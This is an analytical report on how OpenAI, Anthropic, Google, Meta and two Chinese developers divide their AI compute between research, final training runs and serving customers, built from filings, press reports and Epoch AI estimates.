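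10% may also be too low even as an annual share. On these figures, GPT-4.5 used about a tenth of the fleet's chip-hours in 2024 but accounted for only 6% of the spending, because Epoch AI prices the run at around $2 per H100e-hour, while OpenAI's whole bill, spread over its estimated fleet, comes to about $3.60. At the higher price, GPT-4.5 alone would make up 13% of research compute. The price gap may be smaller if OpenAI had more chips than its power disclosure implies, or if its cloud bill included much besides AI chips.

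### Comparison with MiniMax and Z.ai

Epoch AI's first estimate covered one company in one year. In January 2026, two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong and disclosed their spending on research compute. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released, again shifting the release window by a quarter.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs |
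|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | Q3 2024 to Q2 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The disclosed spending is fairly reliable, though for Z.ai it leaves out hardware the company owns, so the true share there may be lower. The cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a pre-training utilization of 15% to 35%, with each range running from the 10th to the 90th percentile. In each simulated case, they use the same price and utilization for all the models, because they think these depend more on the market and the period than on the model. As a result, errors in either one don't average out across models. If the true price is half the assumed one, every final run costs half as much, and the final runs' share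 of the company's spending is also halved.

MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its training cost $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million, or between 4% and 36% of MiniMax's spending on research compute. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of that spending falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final training but couldn't remove the experiments behind it. Adding Hailuo's range to the 12.2% gives a share between about 16% and 48%, so final runs would still be a minority of the spending, though only barely at the upper end.

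The cost of reinforcement learning is also uncertain. Much of it consists of generating answers, which uses only a small share of a chip's arithmetic capacity, so each operation costs more than in pre-training. Denain and Wu put this share at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The geometric means of these ranges are 10% and about 3%, so the estimated cost of reinforcement learning differs by a factor of three. For a model that does a tenth of its operations in reinforcement learning, using the lower range raises the estimated cost of the whole run by about 44%. The choice of range matters a good deal for recent models, which rely more on reinforcement learning, but little for models trained mostly by predicting text.

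All three percentages are shares of spending, which probably understate the final runs' share of operations. If OpenAI's experiments achieve half the utilization of its final runs, for example, the final runs account for 9.6% of the spending but 17.5% of the operations. The spending share is more useful for forecasting how many chips a run can have, because an experiment that leaves its chips half idle still occupies them.

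The comparison also bears on how cheaply other developers can follow the leaders. A developer behind the frontier can copy methods that others have tested, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. With only three companies and errors this large, the differences between them are not informative. Their similarity is more informative, because companies with annual spending as different as $141 million and $5 billion all appear to use most of their research compute for something other than training the models they release.

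### Research and customers in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which summarizes internal forecasts obtained by The Information. Demand for ChatGPT and for OpenAI's models through other software exceeded expectations, and the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. Sacra, a firm that analyzes private companies, puts the year's inference costs at $8.4 billion, or 52% of the $16.3 billion cloud bill, which leaves about $8 billion for research. Epoch AI likewise estimates that about half went to research, or some 900,000 H100e at the end of the year.

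Other figures from the audited accounts suggest a larger share for research. According to capefearadvisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main compute supplier, $10.59 billion in 2025 that it booked as research and development and $6.05 billion that it booked as cost of revenue. Research is 64% of that total, or 62% if we add the $527 million that OpenAI paid Microsoft under sales and marketing, on the guess that this covers answers to free ChatGPT users. But OpenAI had other suppliers, and the payments to Microsoft may cover more than chips. Half to two thirds is a fair range for research in 2025, which would be 0.9 to 1.2 million H100e at the end of the year.

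This conversion assumes that a dollar buys as much computing power for research as for products. Friar gives some reason to doubt that, writing that OpenAI trains frontier models on "premium hardware" and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure. But premium chips don't necessarily cost more per unit of computing power. At the August 2025 contract prices, an H100 cost $1.30 an hour and a GB200 cost $3.30, which is also $1.30 an hour per H100e.

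OpenAI's research compute grew quickly even as customers used a larger share of the fleet. If research took 74% of the fleet at the end of 2024, it had about 285,000 H100e. A year later it had three to four times as many.

OpenAI planned to shift its compute spending back toward research in 2026. The Decoder reports a forecast of $32 billion for model training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027. Sacra gives projected inference costs of $14.1 billion for 2026, so training would take 69% of the combined $46 billion. That total is close to Epoch AI's figure of about $50 billion for OpenAI's compute spending commitments this year. "Training" in these forecasts must mean all research compute, since no plausible set of final runs would cost so much. At $1.70 an hour, $32 billion pays for an average of 2.1 million H100e over the year, or about 1.7 million if prices are 30% higher.

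In December, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, up from $25 billion in the earlier forecast. Expected revenue had also risen, from $30 billion to $35 billion, so OpenAI was on course to spend about $25 billion more than planned. Dina does not break down the extra spending. Research would get 45% of the year's compute spending if all the extra money went to inference, and 80% if it all went to research. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because revenue exceeded the forecast and unexpected demand had upset the plan for 2025. Some of the $25 billion may not have gone to compute.

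Longer-term totals are even harder to use. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 it would spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030, and that a presentation in July listed $856 billion for compute and infrastructure. Stan cautions that the two categories may differ. The forecasts that The Decoder describes give a third total, $665 billion for training and running models through 2030, of which nearly $440 billion, or two thirds, is for training. OpenAI evidently expects research to remain the larger use of its compute for years, although its forecast for 2025 proved wrong about demand within months.

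Capacity announcements are less informative than the budgets. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) announced that the company had already passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. Secured capacity includes sites that have no chips yet. Four months earlier, OpenAI was running 1.9 gigawatts in total.

### A smaller run on a larger fleet

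Growth in research compute doesn't guarantee a larger training run. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Every previous GPT had used more than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to a change in where extra compute was most useful.

Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the stages that follow it. Around September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made post-training far more productive. Tripling post-training compute then improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it took far less additional compute because developers had been using so little for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques let a developer cut pre-training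 compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could do as well with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training. These are round numbers, and the $200 million is about half of what Epoch AI's cluster estimate for GPT-4.5 implies.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that the company lacked the time. Post-training at that scale would have required many more experiments, each slower and more expensive, as well as high-quality training tasks that OpenAI hadn't yet collected. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and outsiders had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI is unsure how much this influenced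 OpenAI's decision.

The final run shrank while OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. If growth was smooth, OpenAI's fleet had about 800,000 H100e by the middle of 2025. A run on 63,000 H100s, the central estimate for GPT-4.5, would have used 8% of that fleet. GPT-5 presumably needed no more chips than that, unless its run was much shorter or used them much less efficiently. The share of the fleet used by OpenAI's largest run seems to have fallen from about 30% to 8% or less within a year. A forecaster who scaled up GPT-4.5's run in line with OpenAI's fleet would have predicted a run four times as large.

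Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. In the illustration above, post-training starts at a tenth of pre-training, so it would match pre-training after four months. After that, post-training would be such a large share of the total that it could grow only about as fast as total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The main risks to the forecast were shortages of good pre-training data and of tasks for reinforcement learning.

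OpenAI has since released models under the GPT-6 name, but we can't tell from its reported spending for 2026 how much computation went into any of them. It had enough capacity for a much larger run than GPT-4.5's. At the end of 2025, a run of that size would have needed less than 4% of OpenAI's fleet for four months. If OpenAI had given a new model 30% of the fleet, the share GPT-4.5 probably had, the model could have used about 520,000 H100e, eight times as many as GPT-4.5. The prediction is thus very likely to be right, but whether the increase was twofold or tenfold depends on how much of its capacity OpenAI chose to use, and it made that choice differently for its last two generations.

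What counts as "training compute" is also becoming less clear. A developer may train a small model on data generated by a larger one, and Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's training should count toward the smaller one's total. If it should, the amount by which GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 could be smaller than it appears.

### Why the split might be even

The accounts are patchy and the plans unreliable, so a theoretical reason to expect a certain split between research and products would help. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* proposes one. It starts from a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one.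 A year of inference therefore used an amount of compute comparable to one training run, though there is no obvious reason the two should be similar.

Epoch AI's explanation is that training compute and inference compute can substitute for each other. A developer can reach a given quality by training a model more, or by training it less and using more compute on each answer, for example by having it reason at length or make several attempts and keep the best. A developer can also train a small model on extra data, which increases the compute needed for training but reduces the compute needed for each answer.

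Suppose a developer can multiply training compute by some factor and divide inference compute by the same factor with no change in quality. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference can then switch to 10 of each, which cuts its total from 101 to 20. Increasing training compute by 1% reduces inference compute by about 1%, which lowers the total as long as inference is the larger of the two. If training is larger, reducing training compute lowers the total. Total compute is therefore lowest when the two are equal.

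With another exchange rate the balance shifts. If 1% more training saves *r*% of inference, the developer should keep adding to training until training compute is *r* times inference compute:

training share = *r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

Epoch AI gives an example with *r* = 2 and a budget of 300 units. If the developer starts with 150 units each for training and inference, it can raise training by 26% and cut inference by 37%, which lowers the total to about 283 at the same quality. If it starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to 315. The optimal split puts two thirds of the budget into training, as the formula predicts.

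Epoch AI takes its exchange rates from a 2023 review of such techniques by Villalobos and Atkinson. Training a smaller model on more data can cut inference compute by a factor of 5 if training compute increases 16-fold, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.6 and a training share of 37%. Repeated attempts at problems whose answers are easy to check have an *r* of about 2 and a training share of 67%. These rates are averages over the full range in which each technique works, and the review predates reasoning models. Training would take ten times as much compute as inference if *r* were 10, and a tenth as much if *r* were 0.1, but none of the techniques has an *r* close to either value.

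OpenAI's reported splits can be compared with this prediction. The last column shows the exchange rate at which each split would have been optimal.

| Year | Research compute | Inference | Research share | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 2.8 |
| 2025 | $8 billion | $8.4 billion | 49% | 1.0 |
| 2026 (early plan) | $32 billion | $14.1 billion | 69% | 2.3 |

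The figures are consistent with the theory in that neither use exceeds the other by a factor of ten. But the implied exchange rate fell by almost two thirds in a year and was then expected to more than double, and the underlying technology is unlikely to have changed that way. Unexpected demand explains the swing better. Epoch AI's argument depends on a developer knowing in advance how much its models will be used, which OpenAI evidently did not know in 2025.

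A company trains a model before it serves it, so it also makes sense to compare one year's research with the next year's inference. Research's share is 37% when 2024 research is paired with 2025 inference, and 36% when 2025 research is paired with the inference planned for 2026. By this measure, OpenAI's split is steady and leans toward inference. Two pairs of years can't establish a pattern, and the second relies partly on a forecast that has already proved wrong, but they suggest that a high research share in any one year may mostly reflect fast growth.

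A developer loses little by missing the optimum moderately, which weakens the argument as a forecasting tool. If the exchange is one for one, a developer that devotes 74% of its compute to training could save only 12% by moving to an equal split. At 90%, it could save 40%. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to avoid extreme splits, but a product launch or a chip shortage could override their weak incentive to choose 50% over 70%.

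It is also unclear which compute should count as training. The trade-off applies to the training of a particular model, and in 2024 OpenAI's final runs cost about $0.5 billion, a fifth of its combined spending on final runs and inference. The totals in the table also include experiments, failed runs and models that never reached customers. Counting these makes sense if a more heavily trained model requires proportionally more research, but with GPT-5 the final run shrank while research compute grew. Even if the theory is right about how compute is divided between research and products, it doesn't determine how much of the research compute goes into one run.

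A developer may also run out of known ways to reduce inference compute through further training. If demand keeps growing after that, inference will take a growing share of its fleet, regardless of how the company would prefer to divide it.

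## Anthropic: what its 2026 prospectus shows

Forecasters have to piece together OpenAI's division of compute from leaks, forecasts and partial accounts. Anthropic has published firmer totals in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the US public. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and added third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2.

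Anthropic's largest expense is "compute and infrastructure", which covers both training new models and serving customers. It came to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of this expense went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third to serving customers.

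Research accounted for more than $4.5 billion and serving customers for less than $3 billion. The $8.945 billion total is Anthropic's own figure, but the serving share is an estimate and so is less certain. If all computing that didn't serve customers was research, research made up at least two thirds of the total. Its share could be lower because some computing, such as answering free users, may fall in neither group.

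Anthropic's reported 85% profit margin offers a rough check on Downing's estimate. Palazzolo connects the figure to the prospectus in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. "Margin" can mean several things, but if it means the share of first-half revenue left after paying for the computing that served customers, then serving cost $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill. That would fit Downing's estimate and leave up to 73% of the bill for research.

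### Revenue outgrew the compute bill

The quarterly totals show how quickly the relationship between revenue and compute changed. The table combines figures from the filings as reported in Parekh's *AI* (2026), Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), and Sacra's *Anthropic*. Several of the compute figures are approximate because they are derived from published ratios and growth rates.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
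|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 2.96 | $0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $1.72 |

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the four quarters of 2025 add up to about $7.3 billion. That is 8% more than the $6.8 billion in the press reports behind Epoch AI's earlier breakdown ($4.1 billion for training and about $2.7 billion for inference). The two totals agree well, since Anthropic's figure may include infrastructure other than rented chips. This agreement supports the 2025 total but not the split between training and inference, which still depends on a reported gross margin of 40%.

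If both splits are roughly right, the share of compute used for serving fell from about 40% in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026, even though first-half revenue grew 14-fold from a year earlier. One might have expected that growth to leave a smaller share for research.

The 2025 margin helps to explain why they didn't. At a 40% margin, serving costs 60 cents per dollar of revenue, so the $1.16 billion of revenue in the first half of 2025 would have required about $0.7 billion of serving compute. A year later, serving cost at most $3 billion. Revenue growth is the product of two factors:

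revenue growth = growth in serving cost × growth in revenue per dollar of serving cost

14 ≈ 4.3 × 3.3

Serving costs therefore grew at most 4.3-fold, not much faster than total compute costs, which grew 3.8-fold. The rest of the revenue growth came from revenue per dollar of serving compute, which rose at least 3.3-fold. If serving costs had grown as fast as revenue, they would have reached $9.8 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute.

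The factor of 3.3 is harder to explain. Sacra lists several ways for Anthropic to lower the cost of serving, including more efficient models, better utilization and caching, which reuses work already done on repeated text. Utilization may have helped a lot, because Anthropic pays for serving capacity whether or not customers fill it. A shift toward expensive models could also have raised revenue per unit of computing. Anthropic now charges 2.5 times as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for Opus 5.5. The available figures don't separate these effects.

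Demand also rose faster than Anthropic could add chips. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in April 2026 and more than $47 billion by late May. According to UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, Anthropic had five major outages in March, which is consistent with a shortage of serving capacity, though outages have many causes. Some of the improvement in revenue per dollar may therefore reflect customers competing for scarce capacity, and that part would fade as supply caught up.

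A temporary discount also made Anthropic's second-quarter results look better. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic would pay SpaceX less than the full $1.25 billion a month for its Colossus lease while that capacity came online, so its expense in those months understates the computing it was getting. Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute that quarter, less than the 56 cents it had projected.

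### The third quarter

Compute and infrastructure expense rose 78% from the second quarter to the third, while revenue rose 47%. Anthropic attributed the resulting fall in its margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, according to Sacra.

Because prices were higher, the number of chips grew more slowly than the compute expense. If the short-term compute cost 50% more than Anthropic usually pays, the $5 billion would have been $3.3 billion at the usual price, and the total expense would have grown by 48%. Converting the third-quarter expense to chips at the second quarter's average price would then overstate the number of chips by about a fifth.

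Sacra doesn't split third-quarter compute spending between research and serving, and the change in the total is consistent with a wide range of splits. If serving took 15% of revenue, as an 85% margin would imply, it cost $2.5 billion, or 26% of the quarter's compute spending. But Anthropic spent about $1.7 billion more on compute than it would have at the second quarter's ratio of revenue to compute. If all of that extra money went to serving customers, on top of the highest serving cost consistent with the first half (18% of revenue), serving would have taken 49% of compute spending. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that the first-half split is stable.

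Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Customers move quickly to new models, so Anthropic can't cut research spending much without risking sales. This gives some reason to expect research spending to remain high, but not to expect research to take any particular share of the fleet, because new models also attract more use.

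### Inside the research and serving figures

Final training runs took roughly 10% to 23% of research spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. At the same shares, Anthropic would have spent $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion on final training runs in the first half, out of $4.5 billion to $6.5 billion in research spending.

If all of that money went to a single 90-day run at $1.70 per H100e-hour (the price implied by OpenAI's cloud bill), the run could have used about 120,000 to 400,000 H100e. This is a tenth to a third of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of its larger fleet by mid-2026. No evidence from Anthropic supports the borrowed shares, so the calculation only illustrates how much less compute could be available to one model than to research as a whole, even if research gets most of the compute.

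How Anthropic accounts for free users could shift the split in the other direction. Some companies book the cost of serving them as marketing, since it is meant to win customers. If Anthropic does the same, a figure for serving customers may exclude that computing, and a forecaster who assigned everything else to research would count chips used to serve free users as research chips. Each 5% of the first-half bill is about $450 million, so the effect may not be small. OpenAI's accounts have the same problem.

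When Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's Claude models to their own customers, Anthropic pays for computing that it may be unable to move to research. Anthropic records the full revenue from these sales and gives the cloud company a share of that revenue.

Epoch AI estimates that such computing made up about a tenth of Anthropic's total in 2025. The estimate starts from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid its partners. Anthropic shares around half of its gross margin on these sales with the partners, which would be 20% to 40% of the revenue from the sales. The payments therefore imply sales of roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue. Serving took about 40% of Anthropic's compute, so serving these customers took about 10%.

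The figure has probably risen. According to Lorica, the three companies' cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If these sales needed as much computing per dollar as Anthropic's other sales, and serving customers took just under a third of all compute, the marketplace sales accounted for up to 16% of the total, or $1.4 billion. Some marketplace customers may buy products that run on computing Anthropic controls, which would reduce the amount it can't reassign.

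This compute is already counted as part of serving, so subtracting it from research as well would count it twice. But it limits how far Anthropic could expand training by taking capacity from customers. If serving uses 33% of compute and cloud partners control half of that, Anthropic could redirect only about 17% of its total, even if it stopped serving its direct customers altogether.

### Project Rainier

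Anthropic is the sole or main user of Project Rainier, Amazon's campus in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 the campus had more than 600 megawatts of IT power and about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Those chips were about half of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon said it had deployed by early 2026.

A megawatt at Rainier supplies less computing power than a megawatt of newer Nvidia equipment. Each Trainium2 chip accounts for about 871 watts of IT power, which works out to around 750 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates 945 H100e per megawatt for the mix of Nvidia chips in OpenAI's fleet. Applying the Nvidia figure to Rainier's power would overestimate the campus's computing power by about a quarter.

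At that time, a training run confined to the site could use at most its 470,000 H100e. With 16-bit arithmetic and 35% utilization, the whole campus could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ useful operations in 90 days, 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But Anthropic can also use Rainier for experiments or for customers, and its accounts give only a company-wide split, not the split at each campus. If it served customers mainly from other sites, Rainier's research share would be above the company average.

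Anthropic has some freedom to make that choice. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that assigns the company's work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several clouds. Such software can move customer requests away from a site that a training run needs, but it can't turn chips in different places into one tightly connected cluster.

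### Training around customers' hours

The division also changes during the day. Axios has reported that Anthropic shifts training around peak customer hours. A company has to own or rent enough capacity for its busiest hours, and much of that capacity would sit idle at night if it weren't used for training.

Suppose a developer has 1 million H100e. Customers need 500,000 for ten hours a day and 200,000 for the other 14. If the developer reserved 500,000 for customers around the clock, research would get the remaining 500,000. If it instead handed spare chips to research whenever demand fell, the result would be:

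| | Customers (H100e) | Research (H100e) | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten peak hours | 500,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| Fourteen other hours | 200,000 | 800,000 | 80% |
| Daily average | 325,000 | 675,000 | 67.5% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, shifting chips to research when customer demand falls gives research 35% more chip-hours from the same fleet. If costs were assigned by hours used, serving would account for just under a third of them, close to the reported figure for Anthropic, even though customers needed half of the fleet at peak. Anthropic's real demand pattern could be much flatter or steeper.

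A training run that needed the same chips all day could use at most 500,000 of them, not the average of 675,000. It could expand at night, but a synchronized job loses time reorganizing its work when chips join or leave. Experiments and data generation suit the spare hours better because they divide into smaller jobs that can stop and resume. The average research share can therefore overstate the compute available to the largest run, even before the developer sets aside capacity for other research.

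Sudden demand can shift more compute between training and serving than a daily schedule does. According to UncoverAlpha, OpenAI borrowed capacity from its research division in March 2025, when a new image feature brought ChatGPT a million users in an hour. A forecast that assumes a fixed amount of compute for serving would miss both the extra training a developer can do in quiet hours and the interruptions to training when demand surges.

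### Commitments are not capacity

Anthropic has contracted for far more computing than it now uses. Reports on the October filing give different totals because they group the contracts differently. Forlini adds $417 billion of agreements that start in 2026 or 2027 to $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. Tully counts seven service agreements and equipment leases worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. Lorica adds up estimates for individual deals and gets nearly $800 billion.

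The November 2 amendment raised the total to $895.4 billion, according to Sacra. That total includes leases that haven't begun and agreements signed after the end of September. Anthropic will pay about half, $447.5 billion, before 2031 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

The $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 30 is more useful for forecasting the next year than the full $895.4 billion, which covers almost two decades and would mostly pay for chips that haven't been made yet. Third-quarter compute and infrastructure expense was equivalent to $39.5 billion a year. The payments due in those 12 months would be 1.8 times that rate, while the full amount is 23 times the rate.

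If all $69.8 billion went to compute and spending rose smoothly, spending would grow about 2.4-fold a year from the third-quarter level. Anthropic's compute expense had grown almost fivefold in the previous year. Growth may not slow, however, because Anthropic can sign more short-term contracts, as it evidently did in the third quarter. The timing of payments may also differ from the timing of use, since a contract may require payment before the equipment is running.

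Anthropic's ability to pay for its commitments is also uncertain. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what it owed over the following year. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it also planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Anthropic can therefore probably make the next year's payments, but the later ones depend on revenue it has yet to earn.

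Capacity agreements have the same limitation as dollar totals. A funding announcement published by GIC, an investor in Anthropic, mentions agreements with Amazon for "up to five gigawatts". That maximum is more than three times the estimated 1.4 gigawatts Anthropic had from all suppliers at the end of 2025, but the actual amount could be less, and a forecaster still needs to know when each part will open.

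A change in how Anthropic obtains chips will make its expenses harder to interpret. It spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026 because other companies owned almost all the hardware it used. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will pay for chips in data centers that partners build and manage. Forlini reports $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases, excluding interest. A company that buys equipment typically pays near the start but records the expense over several years. Anthropic's annual compute expense could therefore lag behind its cash spending, and dividing either one by a rental price would give a less reliable estimate of how many chips it runs.

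## Google and Meta: one owner, several uses

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and Meta divide their chips among several businesses, including frontier AI. At the end of 2025, Google owned almost three times as much computing power as OpenAI used, but Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had slightly less available than OpenAI did. The estimates for Google's and Meta's labs are based on a few remarks by executives and a lot of guesswork.

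### From Google's chips to DeepMind's

Starting from chip purchases, Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 3.73 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of TPUs and 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. It estimates the total at 4.98 million H100e, with a 90% range of 4.25 to 5.85 million.

Google had not yet installed all of these chips. Epoch AI assumes a lag of 1.5 to six months, which leaves about 69% of the fleet, or 3.42 million H100e, in operation. (The earlier figure of 4 million assumes a lag of exactly three months.) The lag matters a lot for Google because its fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2025. At that pace, more than a quarter of the chips it owned in December were less than three months old.

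Google has given a number only for the next step, the share of its machine-learning compute that goes to Google Cloud. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said the share was around half in 2025. It isn't clear whether she meant half of the power, the cost or the arithmetic capacity, so Epoch AI uses a range of 45% to 55%.

Epoch AI then has to guess how much of each half to attribute to DeepMind. Its medians are 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half:

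DeepMind's share = (50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46%

Applying this to 3.42 million H100e gives about 1.6 million. Epoch AI's simulation, which varies all the inputs, has a median of 1.58 million and a 90% range of 1.01 to 2.55 million.

### Gemini inside Google Cloud

Google Cloud rents chips from its half to outside customers, including Anthropic, and also uses them to run DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. OpenAI's total includes the chips that serve its own business customers, so a fair comparison has to keep the Cloud chips that run Gemini in Google's total rather than subtract Cloud's whole half. In the median case, those Gemini chips come to about 600,000 H100e.

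Counting everything outside Cloud as DeepMind's would also be wrong, although the total, 1.7 million H100e, looks about right because two errors nearly cancel. The count leaves out the 600,000 H100e that run Gemini in Cloud and includes some 740,000 that Google uses for things like ad recommendations, translation and maps.

Forecasters of training need to estimate DeepMind's research compute rather than its total. DeepMind's research doesn't run on Cloud's half of the fleet, so all of it has to fit into DeepMind's part of the other half, about 970,000 H100e in the median case. That part also runs the Gemini app and the AI answers in Google Search. Subtracting Cloud's half is therefore a sensible first step in estimating research compute, although it is a mistake when estimating DeepMind's total.

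The evidence for the two guesses is indirect. Epoch AI caps its estimate of Gemini's part of Cloud by comparing Google with its competitors. It believes Google ranked third in sales of AI to businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's inference for all its customers used less than 1 million H100e. If inference took 40% of Anthropic's fleet, as its 2025 accounts suggest, that inference used about 480,000 H100e. Capping Gemini's business use at that level would lower DeepMind's total to about 1.45 million. However, Google may use more computing per dollar of sales than Anthropic does, so its lower sales don't prove that Gemini's business use took less computing.

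For the internal half, Epoch AI looks at an expense that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports as "Alphabet-level activities". This expense, which is mostly shared AI research, came to $16.8 billion in 2025, close to OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development expenses. Google probably gets more computing for its money because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI puts its cost below $1 per H100e-hour. If half of the expense went to compute, DeepMind would have had over 1 million H100e for research alone.

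Epoch AI thinks that may be too high, and it doesn't fit the median case, which has only 970,000 H100e for research and consumer products together. So either less than half of the money buys compute, or DeepMind's share of the internal half is above 57%. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure, attributing roughly 40% of all Google's compute to DeepMind's training. That would be 80% of the half outside Cloud, leaving a tenth of Google's fleet for the Gemini app, advertising, YouTube and everything else. SemiAnalysis's estimate is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement unless the two percentages measure different things.

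DeepMind thus probably had about 1 million H100e of research compute at the end of 2025, or a little less. OpenAI had 0.9 to 1.2 million, so Google's much larger fleet doesn't seem to have given its lab a clear advantage in research.

### Meta's recommender systems

Meta has no cloud business on Google's scale. The main competing use for its chips is recommender systems, which predict how each user will respond to posts and advertisements. The largest are transformers, the same kind of neural network as a language model, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. They make trillions of recommendations a day and support an advertising business that takes in over $200 billion a year. A better recommender raises revenue almost immediately, so Meta has to weigh training a new language model against using the same chips for systems that already earn money.

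In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than generative AI. This is limited evidence of how Meta uses its chips, because the core business also includes non-AI spending. In an example from Epoch AI, AI accounts for 70% of capital spending and the core business for 51%. The core business's share includes the 30% that is non-AI spending, which leaves 21% for recommenders, less than a third of the AI spending.

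Other estimates suggest a roughly even split. Industry analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis estimates that about half of the compute Meta added that year went to Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Later in 2025 Meta shifted its priorities toward frontier AI. It hired aggressively from competitors, spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI, and promised its lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". A small team can have a lot of compute per researcher without much in total, so we can't infer from that promise how many chips moved. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the lab gets 52% of Meta's operating fleet, with a range of 33% to 81%, and it calls this judgment "vibe-sy".

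The rest of the calculation resembles Google's. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, a fifth of it in AMD chips and the rest in Nvidia chips, and had about 1.72 million in operation. The lab's share of that is roughly 890,000 H100e.

Epoch AI adds about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity. Meta had signed contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius worth $7 billion to $8 billion a year in total, but little of this capacity was running by December 2025. CoreWeave's accounts imply that Meta was paying CoreWeave at most about a third of the full annual rate even in early 2026. Epoch AI therefore assumes Meta was spending around $1 billion a year on rented chips, and allows a 25% chance that it was spending nothing. The final estimate for the lab is 996,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

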